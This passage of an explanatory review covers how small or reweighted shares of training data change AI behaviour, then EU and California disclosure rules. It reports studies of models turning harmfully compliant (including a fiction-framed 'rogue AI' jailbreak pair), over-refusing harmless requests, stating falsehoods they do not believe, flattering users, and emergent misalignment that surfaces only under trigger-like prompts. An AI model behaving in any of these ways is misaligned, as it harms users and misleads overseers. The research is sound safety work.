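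Deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and repeating DPO cut the rate of harmful responses by 63 percent. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut it by 78 percent. Early in DPO, when the model does not yet prefer either response, swapping a pair changes the training signal twice as much as deleting it, because swapping reverses the pair's effect instead of removing it. The reduction from swapping was much less than double the reduction from deleting, partly because a reduction cannot exceed 100 percent.

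The success of swapping and the pairs themselves both suggest that many labels were wrong. At the top of the ranking, the accepted responses include sexual stories about fictional characters and a poem mocking a public figure's looks, while the rejected responses are refusals. At the bottom, the accepted response to a request for a sarcastic review of a children's television programme is a refusal. Some of these labels are errors by almost any standard, but whether a model should write a mocking poem depends on the developer's policy. An automatic swap of 30,000 labels changes thousands that depend on policy in this way, without anyone reading the pairs.

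Swapping pairs slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K, and the drop grew with the number of pairs swapped. The study's main text describes deletion as harmless to XSTest performance, but the appendix reports slightly more over-refusal after both deletion and swapping.

The largest reduction, 84 percent, came from dropping every pair with a response from any of four source models. The researchers chose the four using a variant of the probe that compares each training pair with all 150 differences separately and keeps the best match. This reduction is weaker evidence about small changes to the data because, if the 20 models contributed equally, 37 percent of pairs would include a response from at least one of the four. Removing that much preference data might weaken anything DPO teaches. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models.

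### How the probe compared with other methods

Goodfire's researchers tested two other ways of ranking the pairs. In one, GPT-5-mini rated how toxic each response was, and they ranked pairs by the difference. In the other, they adapted LESS, a method that finds training examples whose gradients resemble those of chosen target examples. The probe gave the largest reduction when they deleted 30,000 pairs. Both alternatives did better when they deleted 3,000 pairs (0.8 percent of the data), the smallest number tested, so the probe is not clearly the best choice for a developer who wants to change very little data.

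Scoring the whole dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100 chip and cost $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. Those figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 prompts that the probe and the gradient method both used. The judge needed only a short written instruction. The search for the prompts sampled 100 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without a formatting instruction, from each of two models. This produced 3.2 million responses for GPT-5-mini to score, which would cost about $2,100 at the price per response implied by the judge's $500 total.

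All three methods require knowing about the behaviour first. Goodfire's researchers also tried to discover unwanted changes by grouping test prompts and training pairs with similar differences in activations. The grouping revealed a general rise in compliance with harmful requests, but they do not claim that it would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

### The same problem in newer preference data

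*Anatomy of Post-Training*, a later study from the same company, found that the problem seen with OLMo 2 also occurred with Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. DPO on this data made four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters less likely to refuse harmful requests. It also reduced their needless refusals, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, describes the same trade-off between better general capabilities and more compliance with harmful requests.

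Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plainer account of that work, traces much of the lost safety to pairs in which a dangerous request is framed as fiction. In one, the user describes a world without ethics and asks a "rogue AI" character to find a drug dealer. The accepted response plays along and the rejected one refuses. The trained model had tried to answer a request for illegal gun modifications as material for a thriller, but it refused after the researchers corrected for such pairs.

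Deletion did not always work on this data either. Dolci contains a cluster of pairs that reward fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish. The researchers removed these pairs by searching for telltale text, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data. They suggest that the model already tended to write them, and that other fiction in the preference data was enough to amplify this tendency.

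*Anatomy of Post-Training* also tests reward shaping, which changes the training objective instead of the data. It replaces the reward r for a response with r − λs, where s measures how strongly the response shows an unwanted concept and λ sets the strength of the correction. For a wanted concept, it adds λs instead. Deleting pairs can only stop a model from learning from them, whereas a large enough λ can make the model refuse more than training on the data alone would. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing needless refusals.

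### How few safety examples it takes

Small amounts of safety data can affect refusal. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and used the combined data to fine-tune early open models that had no safety training. Without the safety examples, 44 of 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples (0.5 percent of the data), and 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4 to 4.8 percent) reduced it substantially.

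With 2,000 examples, or 9 percent of the training data, LLaMA 7B gave needlessly cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Its scores on standard capability tests hardly changed, so those tests alone would not have revealed the problem. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I...") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models trained to refuse instructions.

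A model that has already learned to refuse may need much less data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models on 100 harmful examples, after which the models complied with 95 to 99 percent of harmful requests. They then trained each model for ten passes on a single example, a refusal of a request to bypass security checks. Compliance fell to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 percent in Mistral 7B and 10 percent in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 1.5, 24 and 12 percent before the harmful fine-tuning.

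That single refusal was the only data in the final stage, so its share of the training weight was 100 percent. The result does not show that one refusal among thousands of ordinary examples would have any effect. The study measured harmful compliance, task performance and general ability, but not over-refusal, which is an important omission because the repaired models refused more than the originals.

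Zhang and colleagues explain the result by comparing gradients. The main directions of the gradient from one general refusal overlapped with those from a large set of refusals by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. Different refusals therefore push a model in much the same direction. General refusals worked better than ones about a specific danger. In Llama 2 7B, a refusal about malware left compliance at 16 percent, while three general refusals brought it to 0.3 percent or less. Adding more safety examples improved safety little and reduced accuracy on the model's task.

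Studies of safety data mixed into ordinary fine-tuning also find that more is not always better:

- *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports diminishing gains in safety and more needless refusals on XSTest as the number of safety examples grows. Small sets chosen to cover different behaviours and kinds of harm did better.
- *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety data into fine-tuning on GSM8K. A few examples from a dataset called Aegis greatly reduced the success of attacks, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With data from BeaverTails, which may be noisier, safety got worse as the share increased.
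- *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, and on both together. With 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 examples, training on the reasons alone led to the fewest false refusals.

The finding about reasons may help explain the poor XSTest scores in the rewriting experiment. Luo and colleagues used stock refusals that could be attached to any request, so the responses did not teach the model what made a particular request harmful. Refusals that gave a specific reason might have reduced helpfulness less, but the experiment did not include any.

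### Why deletion worked in one study and not the other

The two studies of OLMo 2 7B differ in at least five ways, any of which might explain why only one found a large effect from deletion.

| | SFT study | Preference study |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | SFT | DPO |
| Examples deleted | 1,600 of 64,000 (2.5%) | 30,000 of 378,000 (7.9%) |
| Selection method | Influence functions | Probe |
| Behaviour | Refusal of harmful requests in general | Compliance when a request includes a formatting instruction |
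| Model before this stage | Not yet an assistant | Already refused these requests |

The selection method is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the judge and the gradient method also reduced harmful compliance in the preference study. Luo and colleagues also tried other selection methods, but only for rewriting. The share of data deleted may matter more. Luo and colleagues found no trend in abstention up to 5 percent, but they did not try 8 percent or vary the share for safety. The swapping experiment supports the view that mislabelled pairs caused much of the harmful compliance, but a control that swapped random pairs from the same safety-related prompts would make the evidence stronger. Neither study made the same deletion in both SFT and DPO to test whether the training stage matters.

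Deletion may work when the model already behaves well and the developer can remove most of the data that would change its behaviour. This explanation is plausible but untested. The SFT version of OLMo 2 7B already refused the harmful requests, so deleting the pairs that taught compliance kept its behaviour closer to what it had been. In the SFT study, the model was still learning to refuse, and deleting 1,600 examples probably left many other refusals in the data. If safety examples made up 4 percent of the 64,000, as in the data for Olmo 3 Think, there would be about 2,500. Even if all 1,600 deleted examples were refusals, about 900 would remain, and Bianchi and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 could be enough.

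This would also fit the exception that Rosser and Lee found, where deletion may have removed nearly all the safety data. It fits the fan fiction case as well, where the preference pairs were only a small part of what taught the habit.

A developer could test the explanation by fine-tuning OLMo 2 7B on the same general data with 0, 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 safety examples. If refusal stays about the same from 2,500 down to 500 and then drops sharply, deletion failed because enough safety examples remained. If refusal declines steadily, the examples deleted on the basis of influence scores were probably the wrong ones. Repeating the preference experiment with only 2.5 percent of the pairs, chosen by influence functions, would help separate the effect of the training stage from the effects of the amount of data and the method.

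## Truthfulness and character traits under small shares of fine-tuning data

Admitting ignorance is only one part of being truthful. Suppose a user asks a model where a little-known composer was born. The model may have learned the wrong town in pretraining, which is a false belief. Or it may have learned nothing about the composer and make up a town, which researchers call hallucination. A habit of saying "I don't know" is separate from both. A change in the training data can improve one of these parts of truthfulness without improving the others.

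### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning data often contains facts that the model did not learn in pretraining, and many researchers suspected that such data teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, simple factual questions and collected 170 answers to each. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

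A larger share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data lowered accuracy on new questions, but mostly late in training. The model learned the familiar facts first, and its accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned few of the unknown ones. Deleting every unknown example, which is a direct test of reweighting, made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes, when the model had learned the whole dataset, deletion improved accuracy, especially where the unknown share was largest.

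Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one kind of fact at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns cover only questions that the original model reliably answered correctly.

| Facts in training | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
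| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Rarely answered correctly | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model got only 56 percent of the well-known facts right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) therefore treats the problem as forgetting. Training worked best on facts that were already partly familiar to the model, so a developer who kept only the most familiar examples would lose some accuracy.

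A few percent of unknown facts should do little harm. Across all their runs, Gekhman and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the same for unknown facts. Replacing 5 percent of the data with unknown facts, and training until the model has learned everything, would lower accuracy by 0.05 × (7.3 + 8.3), or about 0.8 points.

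The test counted only exact correct answers, so a model that admitted ignorance would have scored no better than one that guessed.

### Fitting responses to what the model knows

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work which found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If those responses confidently state facts, the model will probably do the same, which is a reason to change the responses themselves.

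Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, edited 3,468 volunteer-written conversations to remove factual claims that the base model did not appear to know. For each factual claim in a response, they asked the base version of Qwen3 4B five questions, each twice. They counted the claim as known if at least two questions drew a matching answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. Another model then removed the unknown claims, about a fifth of those that required factual knowledge, and replaced the response with a refusal if too little remained. They call this method Recall Rewrite. An older method, UNIT-cut, removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability.

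The table shows how the fine-tuned models did when asked for biographies of 500 people. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Unsupported claims, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 9,000 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 2,000 |

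UNIT-cut removed about a third of the made-up claims but didn't make the model more willing to admit ignorance. Recall Rewrite reduced made-up claims and made the model more willing to admit ignorance, but it also halved the number of correct claims. It raised a common summary score from 34 to 76, mostly because that score counts every refusal as fully accurate. The refusals were well placed, since nearly all concerned subjects about which the ordinary model made things up. On a second test with more varied subjects, the model also refused to describe some well-known ones.

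Both methods rewrite responses, so they provide little evidence about the effect of reweighting data. Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims while keeping the data otherwise identical, and report that this reproduced the causal link with hallucination.

### False statements without false beliefs

Training can also make a model state things it does not seem to believe. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model went on to give similarly wrong answers to new questions. But when it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, it still gave the right one a higher probability. A probe for truthfulness gave a less clear result, because after training it scored the wrong answers as more like true statements than before. A language model's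 "beliefs" may therefore depend on how researchers measure them.

A further experiment used 12 recent events whose true outcome the model strongly favoured. For each event, the researchers produced two datasets that asserted the same false outcome. They generated one with an instruction to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and the other with a description of a world in which it was true. Models trained on either dataset repeated the false claim, so their answers alone did not reveal which outcome they favoured internally. Most models trained on the described-world dataset favoured the false outcome, whereas those trained on the instructed dataset favoured the true one more often.

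### Predicting a trait from the training data

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, sycophancy and hallucination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find one. For malice, researchers prompt a model to act maliciously and then harmlessly, and a judge model discards answers that do not show the requested character. The vector is the average activation on the malicious answers minus the average on the harmless ones. Adding it to the model's activations strengthens the trait.

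Chen and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved a model along each vector, and found that the shift correlated strongly with how much the model's answers showed the corresponding trait. They also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors before fine-tuning to flag datasets likely to cause such a shift. The projection-difference score described earlier comes from this work, and the vector filter that Kowal and colleagues applied to volunteers' chats is a simplified version of it.

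Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a limit to this kind of prediction. As the wrong answers in their training data became more wrong, the data projected more strongly onto the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and the fine-tuned models drifted along the same vectors. But the two datasets about each false event had similar projections, even though one made the model behave worse. The projections seem to reflect falsehood in the data but not how much harm it would do.

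The directions form very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract them after 0.22 percent of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. Fine-tuning probably strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, which would help explain why a little data can sometimes change behaviour so much.

Evidence on the source of sycophancy is mixed. *Anatomy of Post-Training* reports that it arose from ordinary preference training, whereas planting other traits required writing new preference pairs and rewriting about 5 percent of the SFT responses. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering towards sycophancy had less effect after preference training. This seems to conflict with the first result but may not, because they measured the increase over the model's normal behaviour, and a model that already flatters more has less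 room to increase. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) projects the data from every training stage onto a sycophancy direction, and treats a high projection only as suggestive. Retraining without the high-projection data would be a stronger test.

### Emergent misalignment and the share of bad data

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training on bad advice. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

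Researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature they call a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. A plausible explanation is that the model can predict bad advice more easily by imitating a character who would give it, and that this character has other bad habits.

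To find out how much incorrect data causes misalignment, Wang and colleagues varied the incorrect share of a 6,000-example dataset. Misalignment appeared at 25 percent with subtly wrong health advice, but not until 75 percent with insecure code. The toxic-persona feature was already more active at 5 percent, when the tests still detected no misalignment. A developer could use the feature as an early warning, but these results do not show that 5 percent incorrect data changes behaviour.

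Good examples in a fine-tuning mixture seem to weaken the misalignment that bad ones cause. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on a random 5 percent (about 295 examples) of a dataset that contained only bad career advice, and this misaligned the model slightly more than the full dataset did. OpenAI's mixtures needed 1,500 bad health examples to misalign a model when they also contained 4,500 good ones. The models and topics differed, so the comparison is only rough.

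The choice of bad examples also matters. Training on one selected 5 percent of the career data led to misaligned answers up to 60 percent of the time, while training on a different 5 percent led to them only 20 percent of the time. A single pass over 1 percent of the data, or 59 examples, had little effect. But when Paulo and colleagues repeated the 59 most influential examples to match the number of updates in a full run, they reproduced most of that run's misalignment. Repeating the 59 least influential examples barely raised misalignment.

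These experiments by Paulo and colleagues reweight existing examples by dropping some and repeating others. OpenAI's mixtures replace good responses with newly written bad ones. Neither study gave extra weight to a small bad share inside a mostly good dataset, which is the case closest to steering by reweighting. Bad examples that make up 5 percent of the data would need a weight of about 6.3 to count for 25 percent, by the formula for effective share. Whether that would have the same effect as 1,500 different bad examples is unknown. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found, in the one model it tested, that a fixed amount of bad data had a larger effect when spread over several topics than when concentrated in one, so variety may matter as well as total weight.

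Studies that report low rates of misalignment need a control model fine-tuned on harmless data. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data and still classed 4.5 and 5.9 percent of coherent answers as misaligned. Other researchers had reported a misalignment rate of about 4 percent after training on insecure code.

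How wrong the examples are can matter as much as their share of the training data. In mathematics, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues saw misaligned answers rise from 4 percent with mildly wrong solutions to over 60 percent with nonsensical ones, although none of the solutions was harmful. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, however, had found slightly more misalignment after subtly wrong advice than after obviously wrong advice. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because OpenAI's grader set aside absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and obviously wrong data produced more of them.

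Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that misalignment comes from training a model to assert what it still represents as false. In their experiment on events, the models that kept favouring the true outcome were the most misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 across the datasets written under the bare instruction. The described worlds caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Such data is hard to find with a filter, as Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2 percent of any of these datasets, compared with at least 76 percent of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

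### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Diluting bad data can hide its effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate rose to 22 percent for the model trained on 20 percent insecure code and 25 percent for the one trained on 90 percent. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 31 and 43 percent.

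GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a set of recipes in which 20 percent were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were safe. It then behaved normally on general questions, but when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, it gave a misaligned answer 8.7 percent of the time. A test for a small share of bad data should therefore include prompts that resemble that data.

The same caution applies to repair. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on good examples in batches of four. After 35 steps, or about 140 examples, misalignment had fallen to 0.1 percent with secure code and 0.5 percent with correct health advice. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully disappeared after 180 steps. Dubiński and colleagues found that 0.41 percent of answers under the coding prompt were still misaligned after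 training on 10,000 good examples. In both studies, as in the repair with a single refusal, the final stage of training used only good examples.

General good behaviour may also fail to prevent a narrow problem. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on acceptable advice about choosing animals by sex, as farmers do. The models' rate of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women rose from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29–51 percent. In a similar experiment on privacy, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to 1,000 training examples did not reliably help, but adding examples about the affected subject did. The usual test for emergent misalignment barely detected the change. These experiments all used new data rather than reweighting existing data.

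### Early stopping

Developers can sometimes avoid misalignment without changing the data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models separately on insecure and secure code. They counted a model as misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code was significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard with both random seeds.

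Misalignment appeared late in training, as did the harm from unknown facts in the work by Gekhman and colleagues. The larger DeepSeek model had learned at least 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other questions got worse. Across seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept an average of 93 percent of task performance, and at least 90 percent in five of the runs.

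Truthfulness declined more often, with 13 runs losing accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Early stopping avoided the loss in 11 of them while keeping an average of 99 percent of task performance. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task. Only 5 of the 15 affected runs showed both problems, so monitoring for only one would often miss the other.

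Stopping fine-tuning early does not prevent harm with every kind of data. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, and no checkpoint avoided this while keeping 90 percent of task performance. Loss of truthfulness was avoidable in four of six cases. Stopping in time seems to be easier when the task is very different from the behaviour the developer wants to protect.

Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant difference at the "safe" checkpoints, but they could have missed a small one. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, whereas the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code counterpart. A lower learning rate may help when a developer cannot choose a checkpoint. For GPT-4o, cutting the rate to 3 percent of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98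 percent of task performance.

### What a single misalignment score hides

Most of these studies reduce misalignment to one percentage, often from only eight questions. EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) present in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, hallucination, sycophancy and discrimination. It uses 3,202 test items and leaves out those on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, it reports

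Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of bad responses before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 60 to 77 percent gives a Δ of 0.425, because the rate has covered 42.5 percent of the distance to the maximum.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. The eight-question score correlated well with the average change (0.84), but it often didn't show which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on the eight questions but a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination. Fine-tuning on a dataset of mathematical errors also gave a score of 0.00, with a Δ of 0.31 for deception. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

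The separate scores are especially useful for truthfulness. In Gemma 4 31B, Δ was 0.425 for deception but only 0.001 for hallucination and 0.011 for sycophancy. A developer who tested only for made-up facts would have missed the rise in deception. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, so the rise in percentage points was smaller than 0.425 might suggest.

EMERGE found no clear link between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The results are compatible, because EMERGE's largest model has 70 billion parameters and the earlier correlation came mainly from models above 200 billion. EMERGE used one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences between behaviours may not recur with another seed.

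### A habit that spread in production

Most of this evidence comes from data that researchers made bad on purpose, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless trait that spread through the company's models by accident. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often. Much of the later increase came from users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that personality.

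The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited, the signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, with mentions rising during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

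Training on the model's own answers may have reinforced its habit of mentioning creatures. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product telling the model to avoid mentioning these creatures.

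The case shows that training for one narrow context can change a model's character elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about data weights, because the 2.5 percent is a share of ChatGPT's responses, not of its training data. OpenAI also changed the reward and the data together, so its account does not show how much filtering the data would have achieved alone.

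## What developers record and disclose about data weights

OpenAI chose to publish its account of the goblins. Neither the European Union nor California requires developers to tell the public how heavily they weighted each part of their training data. Most large developers publish far more about how they want a model to behave than about the data that shapes its behaviour.

### A complete record

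Suppose a company fine-tunes two assistants on the same million conversations. A tenants' group wrote 20,000 of the answers, all in favour of rent control, and a landlords' group wrote 20,000 against it. The rest are ordinary chats. The company trains assistant A on everything at weight 1. For assistant B, it gives the landlords' answers a weight of 5 and the tenants' answers 0.2.

| Source | Examples | Weight in A | Share in A | Weight in B | Share in B |
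|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | 960,000 | 1 | 96.0% | 1 | 90.2% |
| Tenants' group | 20,000 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Landlords' group | 20,000 | 1 | 2.0% | 5 | 9.4% |

Both assistants would have the same list of sources and sizes, although B's training gives one side of the argument 25 times as much weight as the other. Adding the weights to the list still would not show whether B argues against rent control more often, because reweighting often had no predictable effect in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. A useful record therefore also needs test results. For B, it might contain the following.

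| Entry | Assistant B |
|---|---|
| Sources | The three collections, with their authors, dates and versions |
| Weights | 1, 0.2 and 5, applied by multiplying the loss |
| Order | One pass in random order, with the random seed |
| Behaviour targeted | More frequent arguments against rent control |
| Scoring method | None, because the company chose examples by source |
| Random control | The same two weights on 40,000 randomly chosen chats |
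| Side effects | Changes in refusals, accuracy and views on other housing questions |

The record should state how the company applied a weight, because multiplying an example's loss by 5 can have a different effect from showing the example five times. It should also state the order of the training data, since Tice and colleagues found that documents had a much larger effect when added late. Side effects can be the most useful entry. In the reward-model study, the researchers had a readable weight for every training pair, so they could trace needless refusals to 2,112 of them.

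The weights take little space to store. One four-byte number for each of the 2.27 million SFT examples of Olmo 3 Think would take up about 9 megabytes. A developer who sorted pretraining text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers would have 480 weights to record. The random control takes much more compute because it requires further training runs, and for a large model a developer might have to run it on a smaller version.

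### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of all general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but providers do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources. For text, they tick one of three size ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text and a collection a thousandth of that size.

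A provider has to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3 percent of all public data of the same type, such as text or images. If the SFT examples of Olmo 3 Think average 1,000 tokens, the whole set is about 0.04 percent of the pretraining text, so a general description would be enough. A provider that uses only part of a large public dataset must describe its general approach to selecting that part, which is the template's closest requirement to disclosing weights.

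The template also has a section on synthetic data. A developer who added the documents from Tice and colleagues would have to disclose the use of synthetic text and name any model on the market that wrote it. The developer would not have to mention that the documents show AI systems behaving well.

A reweighted model may not need a new summary. Two models can share a summary if its contents would be the same for both, as they would be for assistants A and B. Providers must update a summary when they train a model on additional data, but reweighting existing data doesn't change which data the summary lists.

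The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date its AI Office starts enforcement, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

Regulators can learn more than the public. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories document each model, keep old versions of the documents for ten years, and give information to the AI Office on request. Companies that build products on the model receive part of this information, subject to confidentiality rules. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of the information.

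According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, the documentation includes training methods and the reasons for them. Annex XI of the Act, on which this part of the code is based, also covers what the provider designed the model to optimise for and how the provider selected and curated the data. The annex doesn't mention data weights or repetition. A developer who reweighted data to change a model's politics would arguably have to describe this as a key design choice, and the AI Office could ask for the data weights if it needed them for its work.

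### California's rules

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data on their websites. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve topics for this summary, including the sources of the datasets, their approximate size, and how they serve the system's purpose. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Additional Generative AI Bills Touching Training Data* quotes the statute's definition of training, which includes fine-tuning.

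One of the twelve topics is whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose. Deleting examples or rewriting their responses would probably count as modification. Changing a weight from 1 to 5 leaves the dataset unchanged, so a company could argue that it had nothing to report.

California's rule on when developers must post a new training-data summary is better suited to reweighting than the EU's. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the rule applies when an update, including retraining, materially changes how a system functions or performs. A developer who changed a model's behaviour by reweighting old data might therefore have to post a new summary, though it could be identical to the previous one.

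| Rule | Weights | Repetition | Intended effect on behaviour | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Not required | Not required | Not required | The public |
| EU code of practice | Not listed, but the AI Office can ask | Not listed, but the AI Office can ask | In part, through the reasons for training choices | The AI Office on request, and in part companies that build on the model |
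| California's AB 2013 | Not required | Not required | In part, through the purpose of datasets and processing | The public |

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the California law in court. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and an appeals court heard oral argument in xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remained in force.

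### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their leading models. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so the fall partly reflects a harder test.

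The table shows the percentage of available points that some of the companies earned on three topics. "Data properties" covers the size of the data, its languages and subject areas, and whether outsiders could access or replicate it.

| Company | How it acquired data | Data properties | Policy on model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Google | 33 | 0 | 75 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 75 |
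| xAI | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Meta | 33 | 20 | 75 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 20 | 75 |
| IBM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of all 13 | 31 | 15 | 67 |

Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for data properties. No indicator directly covers weights, repetition or order, although the ones on subject areas and replication come close. The scores are for models that were current in May 2025, so later releases may differ.

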